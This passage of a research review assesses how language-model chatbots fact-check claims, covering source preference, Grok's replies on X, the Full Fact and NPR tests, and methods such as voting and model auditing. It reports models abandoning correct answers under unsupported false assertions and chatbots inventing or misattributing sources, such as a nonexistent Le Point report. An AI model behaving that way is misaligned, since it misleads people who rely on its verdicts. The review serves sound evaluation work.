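Giving the models ten paragraphs instead of five did not consistently help. With outlet descriptions and direct answers, Llama's score fell slightly and Qwen's rose slightly. The researchers say the useful evidence was harder to pick out because the extra paragraphs ranked lower for relevance and made the input longer. That is plausible, but they didn't test the two causes separately.

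Four language-technology researchers also found these conflicts difficult. They answered questions on 20 of the claims and were right about half the time, with or without information about the outlets, partly because they often answered "unsure". The sample is too small to compare people with models, but the results suggest that knowing an outlet's reputation often isn't enough to settle a disagreement. For the Pogba claim, a statement from Pogba himself would be more useful than a rating of either news organisation.

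### The user, the document and the model's own knowledge

When a chatbot checks a claim, it may have to weigh what it retained from training, what the user says and what a document says. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied all three together in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Some prompts included the right answer or a wrong one, attributed to the user, a document or both.

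Documents usually had more influence than users, in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, but the difference was modest. On average, a correct statement from the user improved the odds of a right answer about 90% as much as one from a document. The difference nearly disappeared when the statements were written to fit the question instead of following a simple template.

Most models accepted false statements almost as readily as true ones, which was a larger problem. When a model would have answered wrongly by itself, a correct statement changed its answer to the right one 78 to 90 per cent of the time on average, depending on the question set and who made the statement. When it would have answered correctly, it kept that answer against a false statement only 31 to 41 per cent of the time, even though the false statement came with no evidence.

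Training made models less likely to be misled by false statements, but also less likely to accept corrections. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on questions that came with a mixture of true and false statements. Its accuracy rose from 11 to 52 per cent when the statements were false, but fell from 97 to 90 per cent when they were true. The share of cases in which it replaced its own wrong answer with a correct statement also fell, from 92 to 65 per cent. A fact-checker trained this way might reject more false reports but also keep more outdated information.

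### Preferences for familiar names

A well-known name can also affect which evidence a model selects. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, the models chose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each of 3,855 news events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices shifted towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

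Some of these preferences are sensible. Khan and colleagues found that models picked papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for health topics, but only 19 per cent of the time for computer vision. Others depend on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 per cent of comparisons when it was given the service's full name, but in only 53 per cent when it was given the service's X handle.

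Newer models that run their own searches behave similarly. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers and select results. The researchers first compared results that met the same requirements to find which websites each model favoured or avoided. They then took pairs in which one result met an additional requirement and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two.

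| Website of the worse result | Website of the better result | Worse result selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

Pages from favoured sites might also be better in ways the requirements didn't capture. To rule this out, Song and colleagues swapped the displayed websites but kept the titles and descriptions the same. Depending on the model, the same academic paper was 9 to 21 percentage points more likely to be chosen when it appeared to come from a favoured site. For products, the effect ranged from 19 to 65 points.

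Training can make a model prefer a particular source. Researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with the name of an invented shop. In one set of training examples, a particular shop had the better product 80 per cent of the time. The models later chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time even when both products were equally good. That rate fell to about 50 per cent when each shop had the better product equally often in training.

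Some models chose a favoured shop partly because they assumed it was cheap, although the page gave no price. When Song and colleagues added the same price to both products, all five models they tested chose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 points.

Fact-checking differs from shopping because a source's reputation is legitimate evidence when a checker can't verify what it says. But reputation should matter less when the page shows the data or quotes the record. If models choose studies as they chose products and papers in these tests, they could pass over the more relevant study because it is on a less familiar site. Neither experiment asked for a verdict on a claim, so the size of any effect on fact-checks is still unknown.

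### Reporting that sources conflict

A model can also tell the reader that the sources disagree instead of picking a side. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models fail to do this. The method splits an answer into claims and compares each one with every document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. A document that backs only part of a claim counts as support, so a careful sentence such as "most people should be vaccinated, but some have medical reasons not to" can avoid being marked as conflicted.

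The researchers took 100 disputed questions from Wan and colleagues' data and had three models write short reports from the conflicting passages. The table shows the average share of conflicted claims in each report, so lower is better.

| Model | Basic prompt | Told to hedge and note conflicts | Given detailed rules for doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
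| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

The instructions barely changed the scores, which suggests that the models kept making one-sided claims. But the measure may understate how balanced the reports were. If a report says that one study found a risk and another found none, the method can split this into two claims and mark both as conflicted, even though the report explains the disagreement. Detailed rules encourage such sentences, which may be why Qwen3's score got worse.

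Liu and colleagues had four models answer questions about common misconceptions using ten search results, then showed each model the conflicts found in its answer and let it try again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. Part of this gain came from a general instruction to pay attention to the evidence, and the conflict reports accounted for the other 0.8 to 2.2 points.

Models sometimes gave a worse answer on the second attempt. One question was whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, and the correct answer was that only importing and selling it are illegal. One model answered correctly at first, then switched to the wrong answer because several apparently authoritative pages stated that chewing it was illegal too. The text of the law would have been better evidence than any number of pages describing it, but ConflictScore gives every document the same weight. As a first step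 towards changing this, the researchers had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b assess how trustworthy the documents were before answering again. Its accuracy rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 per cent.

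## How do chatbots check claims in public use, and what sources do they name?

When a claim is clearly true or false, chatbots in public use usually reach the same verdict as other checkers. But they often don't say where the verdict came from, and they make confident mistakes about new images and videos.

### Asking Grok on X

Someone who doubts a post on X can reply "@grok is this true?", and xAI's chatbot Grok will answer in the thread, typically in about a minute. The AI search company Perplexity has run a similar account. The exchanges are public, so researchers can collect them in bulk, which they can't do with private chats.

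According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X added it in March 2025. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. A September 2026 revision gives 1,555,275, according to Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren's study of requests to Grok, *Fact-check?*.

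Wack and Warren collected a 10 per cent sample of the requests from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 480,000, or about 8,000 a day.

Most messages to Grok are not requests for fact-checks. Renault and colleagues found that fact-checking made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that it made up 17.8 per cent of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, while another 36.6 per cent asked for information. The two fact-checking shares aren't directly comparable, because Bobek and colleagues included every language and covered only the bot's first months. In their sample, 76.8 per cent of users asked Grok something only once, but the true share is probably lower, because a random sample can easily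 include just one of a frequent user's messages.

Some requests are jokes or mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify the messages, and it labelled 24.4 per cent as rhetorical or containing no question.

Grok called 40.0 per cent of the posts true and 37.9 per cent false. It gave mixed answers on 20.0 per cent and declined to judge the rest. These are Grok's own verdicts, so they don't establish how many of the doubted posts were accurate. But the mix is very different from that of published fact-checks, which rarely cover true claims. A model that is too quick to answer "false" may therefore do well on fact-checkers' claims and badly on posts from X.

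### Agreement with hired fact-checkers

For the September version of the study by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that both Grok and Perplexity had answered. They could choose "true", "false" or "uncertain". Wack and Warren report that Grok 3, a model from early 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

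Grok could have been right more often than the 57.9 per cent of the time it agreed with fact-checkers, because fact-checkers can also be wrong. Suppose every post has one correct label, each fact-checker finds it 75 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent and split evenly between the other two labels. Two fact-checkers would then agree on 0.75² + 0.25²/2 = 59.4 per cent of posts. A model that was right 73 per cent of the time would agree with either of them on about 58 per cent. On these assumptions, Grok would be almost as accurate as one fact-checker.

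These assumptions could easily be wrong, though. The fact-checkers may have disagreed mostly over whether a post was false or uncertain, while Grok often called false posts true. Grok's mistakes would then be much worse, but the agreement rates could be the same. The fact-checkers may also have shared some mistakes, in which case Grok's correct verdicts on those posts would have counted against it.

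With 188 posts, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so Grok could be several points better or worse than this comparison shows. An earlier version of the study, released in February 2026, used 100 posts and had less favourable results. Grok's answers on X matched the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent agreement between fact-checkers. Renault and colleagues described both bots' rates as significantly below the human rate.

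In that version, Grok models did better when accessed through xAI's developer service than when the bot answered on X. The models accessed through the developer service did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers. Test results for one form of Grok may therefore not apply to another.

The comparison is also with individual fact-checkers, whereas a published fact-check is often a group decision. Matching one hired fact-checker is an easier standard than matching an organisation's whole process, and even the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another on these posts.

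### Agreement with Perplexity and Community Notes

Wack and Warren had no professional verdicts on the posts they studied, so they compared Grok with another model. They took 200 requests that Grok had answered "true", 200 it had answered "false" and 200 it had answered with a mixed verdict. Without seeing Grok's answers, Perplexity's search model, Sonar, then judged whether the central claim of each post was accurate.

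| Grok's verdict | Perplexity: accurate | Perplexity: inaccurate | Perplexity: mixed or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 149 | 28 | 23 |
| False | 36 | 142 | 22 |
| Mixed | 100 | 67 | 33 |

With the last column left out, Perplexity agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. Cohen's kappa for these two rows is about 0.64. Perplexity was given only the text of each post and a note that a picture or video was attached, so it may have misjudged some posts that depended on the attachment.

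These figures look much better than Grok's 57.9 per cent agreement with fact-checkers, mainly because they leave out uncertain cases. Renault and colleagues found in February that the Grok and Perplexity bots gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts they both judged, and opposite ratings, one true and one false, to 13.6 per cent. Among posts that both bots rated true or false, they agreed on at most 79 per cent, which is close to Wack and Warren's result.

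Two models can also agree because both found the same mistaken news report.

Wack and Warren's data also allow a rough check of Grok's consistency. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, 233 received both verdicts when different people asked. Only posts with more than one clear verdict could show a contradiction, and there were at most 4,530 of these, so Grok contradicted itself on at least 5 per cent of them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the June 2025 war and also reported conflicting verdicts.

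A third comparison is between Grok's verdicts and Community Notes, X's system for corrections written and rated by volunteers. X displays a note only if it flags a post as misleading and raters find it helpful enough. Among the posts with displayed notes in Wack and Warren's sample, Grok had called about 650 false and 152 true.

Grok could rarely have copied these verdicts from a displayed note, because only 5.7 per cent of the posts with a displayed note had one before anyone asked Grok. The typical note appeared more than seven hours later. The result is therefore better evidence about new claims than tests where models could look up a finished fact-check, although Grok may still have read news reports or other people's replies.

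Some of the 152 apparent conflicts were milder than they seemed. The posts had 171 displayed notes, and 98 of them said the central claim was false. Most of the others objected to the framing, a detail or missing context. Claude Sonnet 5 sorted the notes into these groups, and nobody checked the results.

People also disagreed about what Grok's verdict was. Two people read 100 of Grok's replies and recorded each verdict as true, false, mixed or declined, without checking the claims themselves. They agreed on 84 replies. They agreed on 71 of the 72 that both read as a clear "true" or "false", but on only 13 of the other 28, which at least one of them read as mixed or declined. Two users who read the same mixed answer from Grok may therefore come away with different verdicts.

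### Claims that nobody has checked yet

The fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on claims that its reporters were about to debunk. From February 2026, they asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing an article, and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Each error is a list entry that can include several models. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers. Grok appears in 23 of those entries and ChatGPT in nine.

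Images and videos account for 27 of the 33 entries. The table shows what happened to some of the errors after Full Fact published its articles.

| Subject | Before the fact-check | After the fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair window | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All three corrected themselves |
| AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models called it real | Grok corrected itself, but the two Gemini models did not |
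| Real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates | Gemini 3.1 Pro called it AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error |
| AI-generated video of a cost of living protest | Grok called it real | Grok repeated the error |
| Whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK | Grok correctly said no, but attributed a false quote to Mamdani | Grok corrected the quote, but said that Mamdani was not the mayor |

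The corrections, some of which cited Full Fact's articles, suggest that the chatbots were often finding answers that humans had supplied. This supports the suspicion that models do better on old claims partly because fact-checks of them are online. But publishing a fact-check didn't always help, even when the chatbots were asked about exactly the same claim.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact used the companies' developer services, which can behave differently from the public apps, and two of the three Gemini models it tested were from an older generation. Google said it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, which "consistently debunked" them. That retest came after Full Fact had contacted Google about the errors, so it can't show how the website would have responded before the fact-checks appeared.

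OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves, which may explain some of the stranger answers. Asked about an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan, ChatGPT said it showed a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro said it showed the back of a bus. Both models may have answered without seeing the picture. But members of the public paste links too, and a chatbot that can't open a picture should say so.

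### Foreign propaganda

A test published two days after Full Fact's report had more encouraging results. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

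To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reach the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots' answers met this standard about three-quarters of the time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) similarly found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed more often than they succeeded, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer summaries than Google's.

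NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search results. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an AI answer failed only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this measure, and AI summaries failed more often. The standard is lenient to both, because a page of results could pass with one good link that few people would click on, and a chatbot could pass with a warning near the end of a misleading answer.

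NPR's results are compatible with Full Fact's. NPR tested the chatbots in mid-July on stories that had first appeared between December and July, so fact-checkers had been able to respond to many of them. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own articles were online. The chatbot errors Full Fact found were also mostly about pictures and videos, while NPR asked written questions about events.

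Both tests consist almost entirely of false or misleading claims, so neither measures how often chatbots reject true ones, as Gemini did with the market fire. Wack and Warren's data suggest that this matters, because people on X often ask about posts that Grok judges accurate.

NPR asked its questions only in English. It reports on a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom, so chatbots may be worse at rejecting a state's propaganda in that state's language.

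### The sources behind the answers

Most of Grok's answers on X give readers little to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4 per cent named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred only to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent gave no evidence. By comparison, GPT-4o Search included a link in 64 per cent of its answers in the PolitiFact experiment.

Even the 30.4 per cent is generous, because an answer counted if it named an outlet or institution. A reader might see only "Reuters" and be unable to tell which article Grok meant. The figures also rely on Claude Haiku 4.5's reading of the answers. Wack and Warren report a human check of the verdicts Claude recorded, but not of its source classifications.

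Models can do better when the format calls for sources, as Community Notes does. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a system that searched the web and X before writing notes. Over three months, the study compared 1,614 of the system's notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum were more positive about the AI's notes, and the reasons they gave suggest they thought it cited better sources. But raters may not have opened the links, and a note can seem helpful without being accurate.

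Chatbots can also name the wrong source. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there, Meta AI answered that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim actually came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

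ChatGPT made a similar mistake in Full Fact's test. It said that a video of a fire in Glasgow matched footage of a burning building in Tel Aviv, and named an Israeli outlet, a date and a street. These details make the answer look well researched, but the outlet had not posted footage of that fire. Naming a source is supposed to make an answer easier to check, but here it would have misled anyone who trusted the answer because it named one.

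Chatbots can also correctly trace a claim to its origin. When NPR asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

Overall, the AI tools in NPR's test cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Claude cited such sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. The sites may have caused these failures, or they may have been most common in search results for stories that few reliable outlets had covered.

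Problems with sources are also common in ordinary answers about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Almost half had at least one significant problem. A third had serious problems with sourcing, and a fifth had major problems with accuracy, such as invented or outdated information.

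If a third of the answers had sourcing problems and a fifth had major accuracy problems, at least one in eight had bad sourcing without a major factual error. A reader who checked only whether those answers were true would miss the bad sourcing. The results are from 2025. The assessors worked for organisations whose journalism the assistants use, so they had reason to care about proper credit. That doesn't make their assessments wrong, but other readers might be less strict about attribution.

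In a more recent test, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 per cent contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers must therefore have failed only on bias or sources. Bias and choice of sources are harder to judge objectively than factual errors, so the 90 per cent figure depends heavily on Forum AI's standards.

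The links in an answer may not support everything it says. In a paper cited by NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A small share of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that a summary can combine several pages and draw on searches the user doesn't see. If so, some of the unsupported claims may be correct, but readers can't confirm them by following the links.

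## What makes a verdict more reliable?

Different methods reduce different kinds of error. Repeating a request and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Adding a second model helps only where the two models make different errors, and better evidence helps only if the model interprets it correctly.

In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues compared several remedies on the same 300 AVeriTeC claims with the same evidence. The table shows the main results. A "definite" verdict is any verdict except "not enough evidence", and the B figures are model sizes in billions of parameters.

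| Procedure | Correct (of 300) | Definite verdicts | Definite verdicts correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B, asked once | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B proposing and auditing | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |

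### Taking a vote

Asking a model to check a claim several times and taking the majority answer makes its verdicts more consistent, but not always more accurate. Suppose the model has to choose between "true" and "false", and its answers vary independently. If it is right 70 per cent of the time on a claim, the majority of five answers will be right 84 per cent of the time. If it is right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 16 per cent of the time.

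In the test, the 9B model read the evidence in a different order each time. Taking a vote across the readings corrected 17 of the errors made with a single reading and introduced seven new ones. This was a gain of 3.3 percentage points, and it used about five times the computation. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 6.7 points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

All five readings agreed on 200 of the 300 claims, so a majority vote could not change the verdict on those. Voting also left most of the errors uncorrected. The single reading and the vote were both wrong on 94 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 81 of them. In an earlier test on 100 claims, which used web pages found by a search, the majority verdict of eight readings was right 48 times and a single reading was right 50 times.

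Asking a model to check its own answer is not a good substitute for voting. According to research that Pavlíček and colleagues review, a model with no new information changes right answers to wrong ones at least as often as it corrects wrong ones.

### Using a larger model

The 27B model was right on 30 fewer claims than the 9B model, mainly because it answered "not enough evidence" on 58 more claims.

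One claim said that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model treated the missing names as a minor gap and returned "supported", the reference verdict. The 27B model and Gemma returned "not enough evidence". The prompt called for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models arguably followed it more closely.

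Whether this caution is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. The 27B model gave 35 fewer correct definite verdicts than the 9B model, but also 22 fewer wrong ones. Someone who can pass undecided claims to a human fact-checker might prefer the larger model, even though its total score is lower.

The result doesn't show that larger models are generally worse at fact-checking. The researchers developed the prompt using the 9B model, and they didn't test whether a different prompt would make the 27B model more willing to decide.

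### Having one model audit another

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure they call a Tribunal, which divides the work among several roles. An "advocate" proposes findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the evidence. A "challenger", which doesn't see the advocate's answer, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Ordinary code then checks that every quotation appears in the evidence.

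Next, an "auditor" reads the quotations without knowing who proposed them or what they are supposed to show. The code accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's. If the accepted findings all agree, they determine the verdict. If the code accepts none, the Tribunal abstains, which the researchers scored as "not enough evidence".

With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal was right on 164 claims, 22 fewer than when the same model was asked once. It abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the model got right when asked once. Usually, the auditor had judged that the proposed quotations neither supported nor refuted the claim.

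Some abstentions came from rigid rules. One claim was that tourism makes up 24 per cent of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave figures of 10, 10.9 and 8.2 per cent. The 9B, 27B and Gemma models all answered "refuted" when asked directly, but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In the version the researchers describe, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule in the code rejected the comparison because the claim didn't say which years it covered.

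The Tribunal did better as a second opinion, when its verdict replaced the single reading's unless it abstained. This raised the 9B model's total of correct verdicts from 186 to 195, which was almost the same as the vote's total and used similar resources. The replacements corrected 16 errors but overturned seven correct verdicts.

The choice of auditor affected the Tribunal's outcomes much more than the choice of proposers. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95 per cent of claims, whichever models proposed the findings. Versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72 to 75 per cent. The 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings from the 9B proposers, while the 27B auditor accepted only 68 from the same proposers. The Tribunal therefore behaved much as its auditor would if asked directly, and was as ready or reluctant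 to decide.

The largest gain came from a Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor. When it could replace the 27B model's verdicts, that model's total rose from 156 to 186. The 9B model abstained less often, so it could correct some of the larger model's needless abstentions. But the 9B model also scored 186 by itself, in less than half the time this Tribunal took.

### Do different models make different errors?

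Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether a second model from another company makes different errors from the first. They applied the kappa formula to whether each verdict was right or wrong. On this measure, 0 means two models' errors overlap only as much as their accuracy would predict, and 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same claims.

Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B, which come from different companies, were both right or both wrong on about 89 per cent of claims, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement score was 0.78, while the two sizes of Qwen scored only 0.52. Using Gemma as the auditor for 27B Qwen proposers did not reduce the errors that the Tribunal shared with Qwen.

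Much of the large overlap between Qwen 27B's and Gemma's errors probably comes from caution rather than from misreading the evidence in the same way. "Not enough evidence" accounts for 113 of Qwen's 141 wrong verdicts and 103 of Gemma's 141. A prompt that encouraged both models to give a definite verdict might reveal more differences. Anyone choosing a second model should compare its errors with the first model's on the same kind of claim, because a different developer doesn't guarantee different errors.

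### Better evidence, and no evidence

The gains from better evidence have been very uneven. Giving models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised their scores enormously, but the summaries contained PolitiFact's ratings. Descriptions of outlets' credibility added a few points at most. Training one small model to ignore repeated text removed most of the bias that repetition caused, but was not shown to make its verdicts more accurate.

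More searching doesn't necessarily help either. In the earlier test by Pavlíček and colleagues, one further search and a second verdict didn't change whether the answer was correct for any of the 100 claims. The 9B model was right on 50 of them, while always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66. With the annotators' evidence, the same model was right on 62 per cent of the 300 later claims, while always giving the most common answer would have been right on only 35 per cent. The two sets have different mixes of labels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that poor evidence was a large part of the problem.

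The researchers also removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages about other claims, so a careful checker would usually decline to decide. The 9B model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model on 21. The Tribunal did so on 38 claims with a 9B auditor and 25 with a 27B auditor.

One of those claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both 9B proposers quoted this passage as evidence against the claim, the 9B auditor accepted it, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". The quotation was genuine, so it passed the code's check. The 27B auditor identified it as irrelevant.

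Depending on the procedure, 63 to 81 per cent of these verdicts matched the reference verdict, perhaps because some of the remaining passages happened to be relevant or because the models remembered something from training. Still, the larger model's caution, which had lowered its score when the evidence was present, helped when it was missing. None of the procedures reliably distinguished between the two situations.

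These results come from open models that fit on one machine, with reasoning switched off and weights compressed to four bits, so stronger commercial models could respond quite differently. Each procedure ran only once. Conflicting claims were overrepresented in the sample, which lowered the Tribunal's score because it got none of the 45 right. The evidence was short answers written by annotators, which are easier to read than whole web pages.

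### Using a model's uncertainty

A model could search for more evidence only when necessary if it had a way to detect when it was likely to be wrong. The confidence a model reports when asked is a poor signal, because it tends to be too high. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combines two other signals.

One is certainty, the difference between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false". If these are 0.55 and 0.45, certainty is only 0.10. The other is consistency between the model's arguments. The model explains the claim once on the assumption that it is true and once on the assumption that it is false, and another program estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other:

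$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \text{average probability of contradiction}$$

A model can be prompted to explain its verdict on the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia twice, once assuming that the claim is true and once assuming that it is false. If the model has learned that the capital is Canberra, it will give that answer both times, so the two explanations agree. Otherwise, each explanation may support whichever assumption was in the prompt.

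| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for the facts on which its explanations disagree |
| Low | High | Works out what information is missing and searches for it |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly until the evidence seems sufficient |

Wang and colleagues measured how far confidence differed from accuracy. If a model is 90 per cent confident about a group of claims but right on only 70 per cent of them, the error for that group is 20 points. On a set of scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had an average error of 23.5 points when it stated its own confidence and 12.9 points with the combined score.

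The verdicts improved less. On claims that require several facts to check, GPT-4o's F1 score for false claims was 0.76 with this method, compared with 0.68 for the best of four existing systems. In a few cases the method did worse than an existing system. With GPT-4o mini, for example, it scored 0.55 on false scientific claims, while the best existing system scored 0.57.

The method can't catch mistakes that the model makes with high certainty under both assumptions, because the system then answers without searching. This may happen when the model has learned a false fact or when a fact has changed since its training.

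The certainty score can also overstate how certain the model is, because it is automatically 1 if the model's two most likely tokens belong to the same verdict, such as "True" and "true". If these have probabilities of 0.28 and 0.26, while "False" and "false" have 0.24 and 0.22, the score is 1 even though the model is split almost evenly between the verdicts, at 0.54 to 0.46.

Fact-checkers also can't work out from a probability what to look at next. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method meant to show which pieces of evidence make a model unsure. CLUE uses the model's attention scores to find pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that the model appears to connect. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The original model then receives the three most important pairs and generates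 an explanation of how they affect its certainty.

To test whether the explanations reflected the models' actual uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted extra words into the text. A good explanation should be more likely to mention an inserted word the more that word changes the model's uncertainty. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between mentions and changes in uncertainty was between −0.13 and −0.03 for three small models from 2024, so the explanations were slightly less likely to mention the words that mattered more. CLUE raised the correlations to between 0.005 and 0.10, but even the highest of these is weak.

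Twelve people also ranked explanations of 40 claims, comparing two versions of CLUE with one ordinary explanation. A random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first about two-thirds of the time. The participants put CLUE first 68 per cent of the time for overall quality, almost the same as chance, and 73 per cent of the time for helpfulness, which is somewhat better.

### Requiring exact quotations

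Another approach is to make every statement easy to check. *Verifiable by Construction*, a September 2026 study, tested whether 14 models could back each of their medical claims with an exact quotation. The models answered 222 invented clinical questions using relevant sections of four American medical guidelines.

The main measure was the share of claims that passed three checks. Each claim needed at least one quotation, its quotations had to appear in the cited section (allowing for differences in formatting and marked omissions), and they had to support every detail of the claim. Code checked whether the quotations appeared in the section, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether they supported the claim. The last column of the table adds claims whose missing support DeepSeek found in the sections the model had read.

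| Model | Has an exact quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after adding missing quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

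Most models could copy a quotation accurately but often chose one that covered only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, said a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 milligrams of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation confirmed the dose and purpose but not when to start. The last column suggests that most details missing from the quotations did come from the guidelines, and that the models hadn't quoted enough.

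Longer sentences are harder to support fully, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4 did. But length doesn't explain the whole difference in support. Among quoted claims of fewer than 25 words, Claude's quotations fully supported the claim 59 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5.4's.

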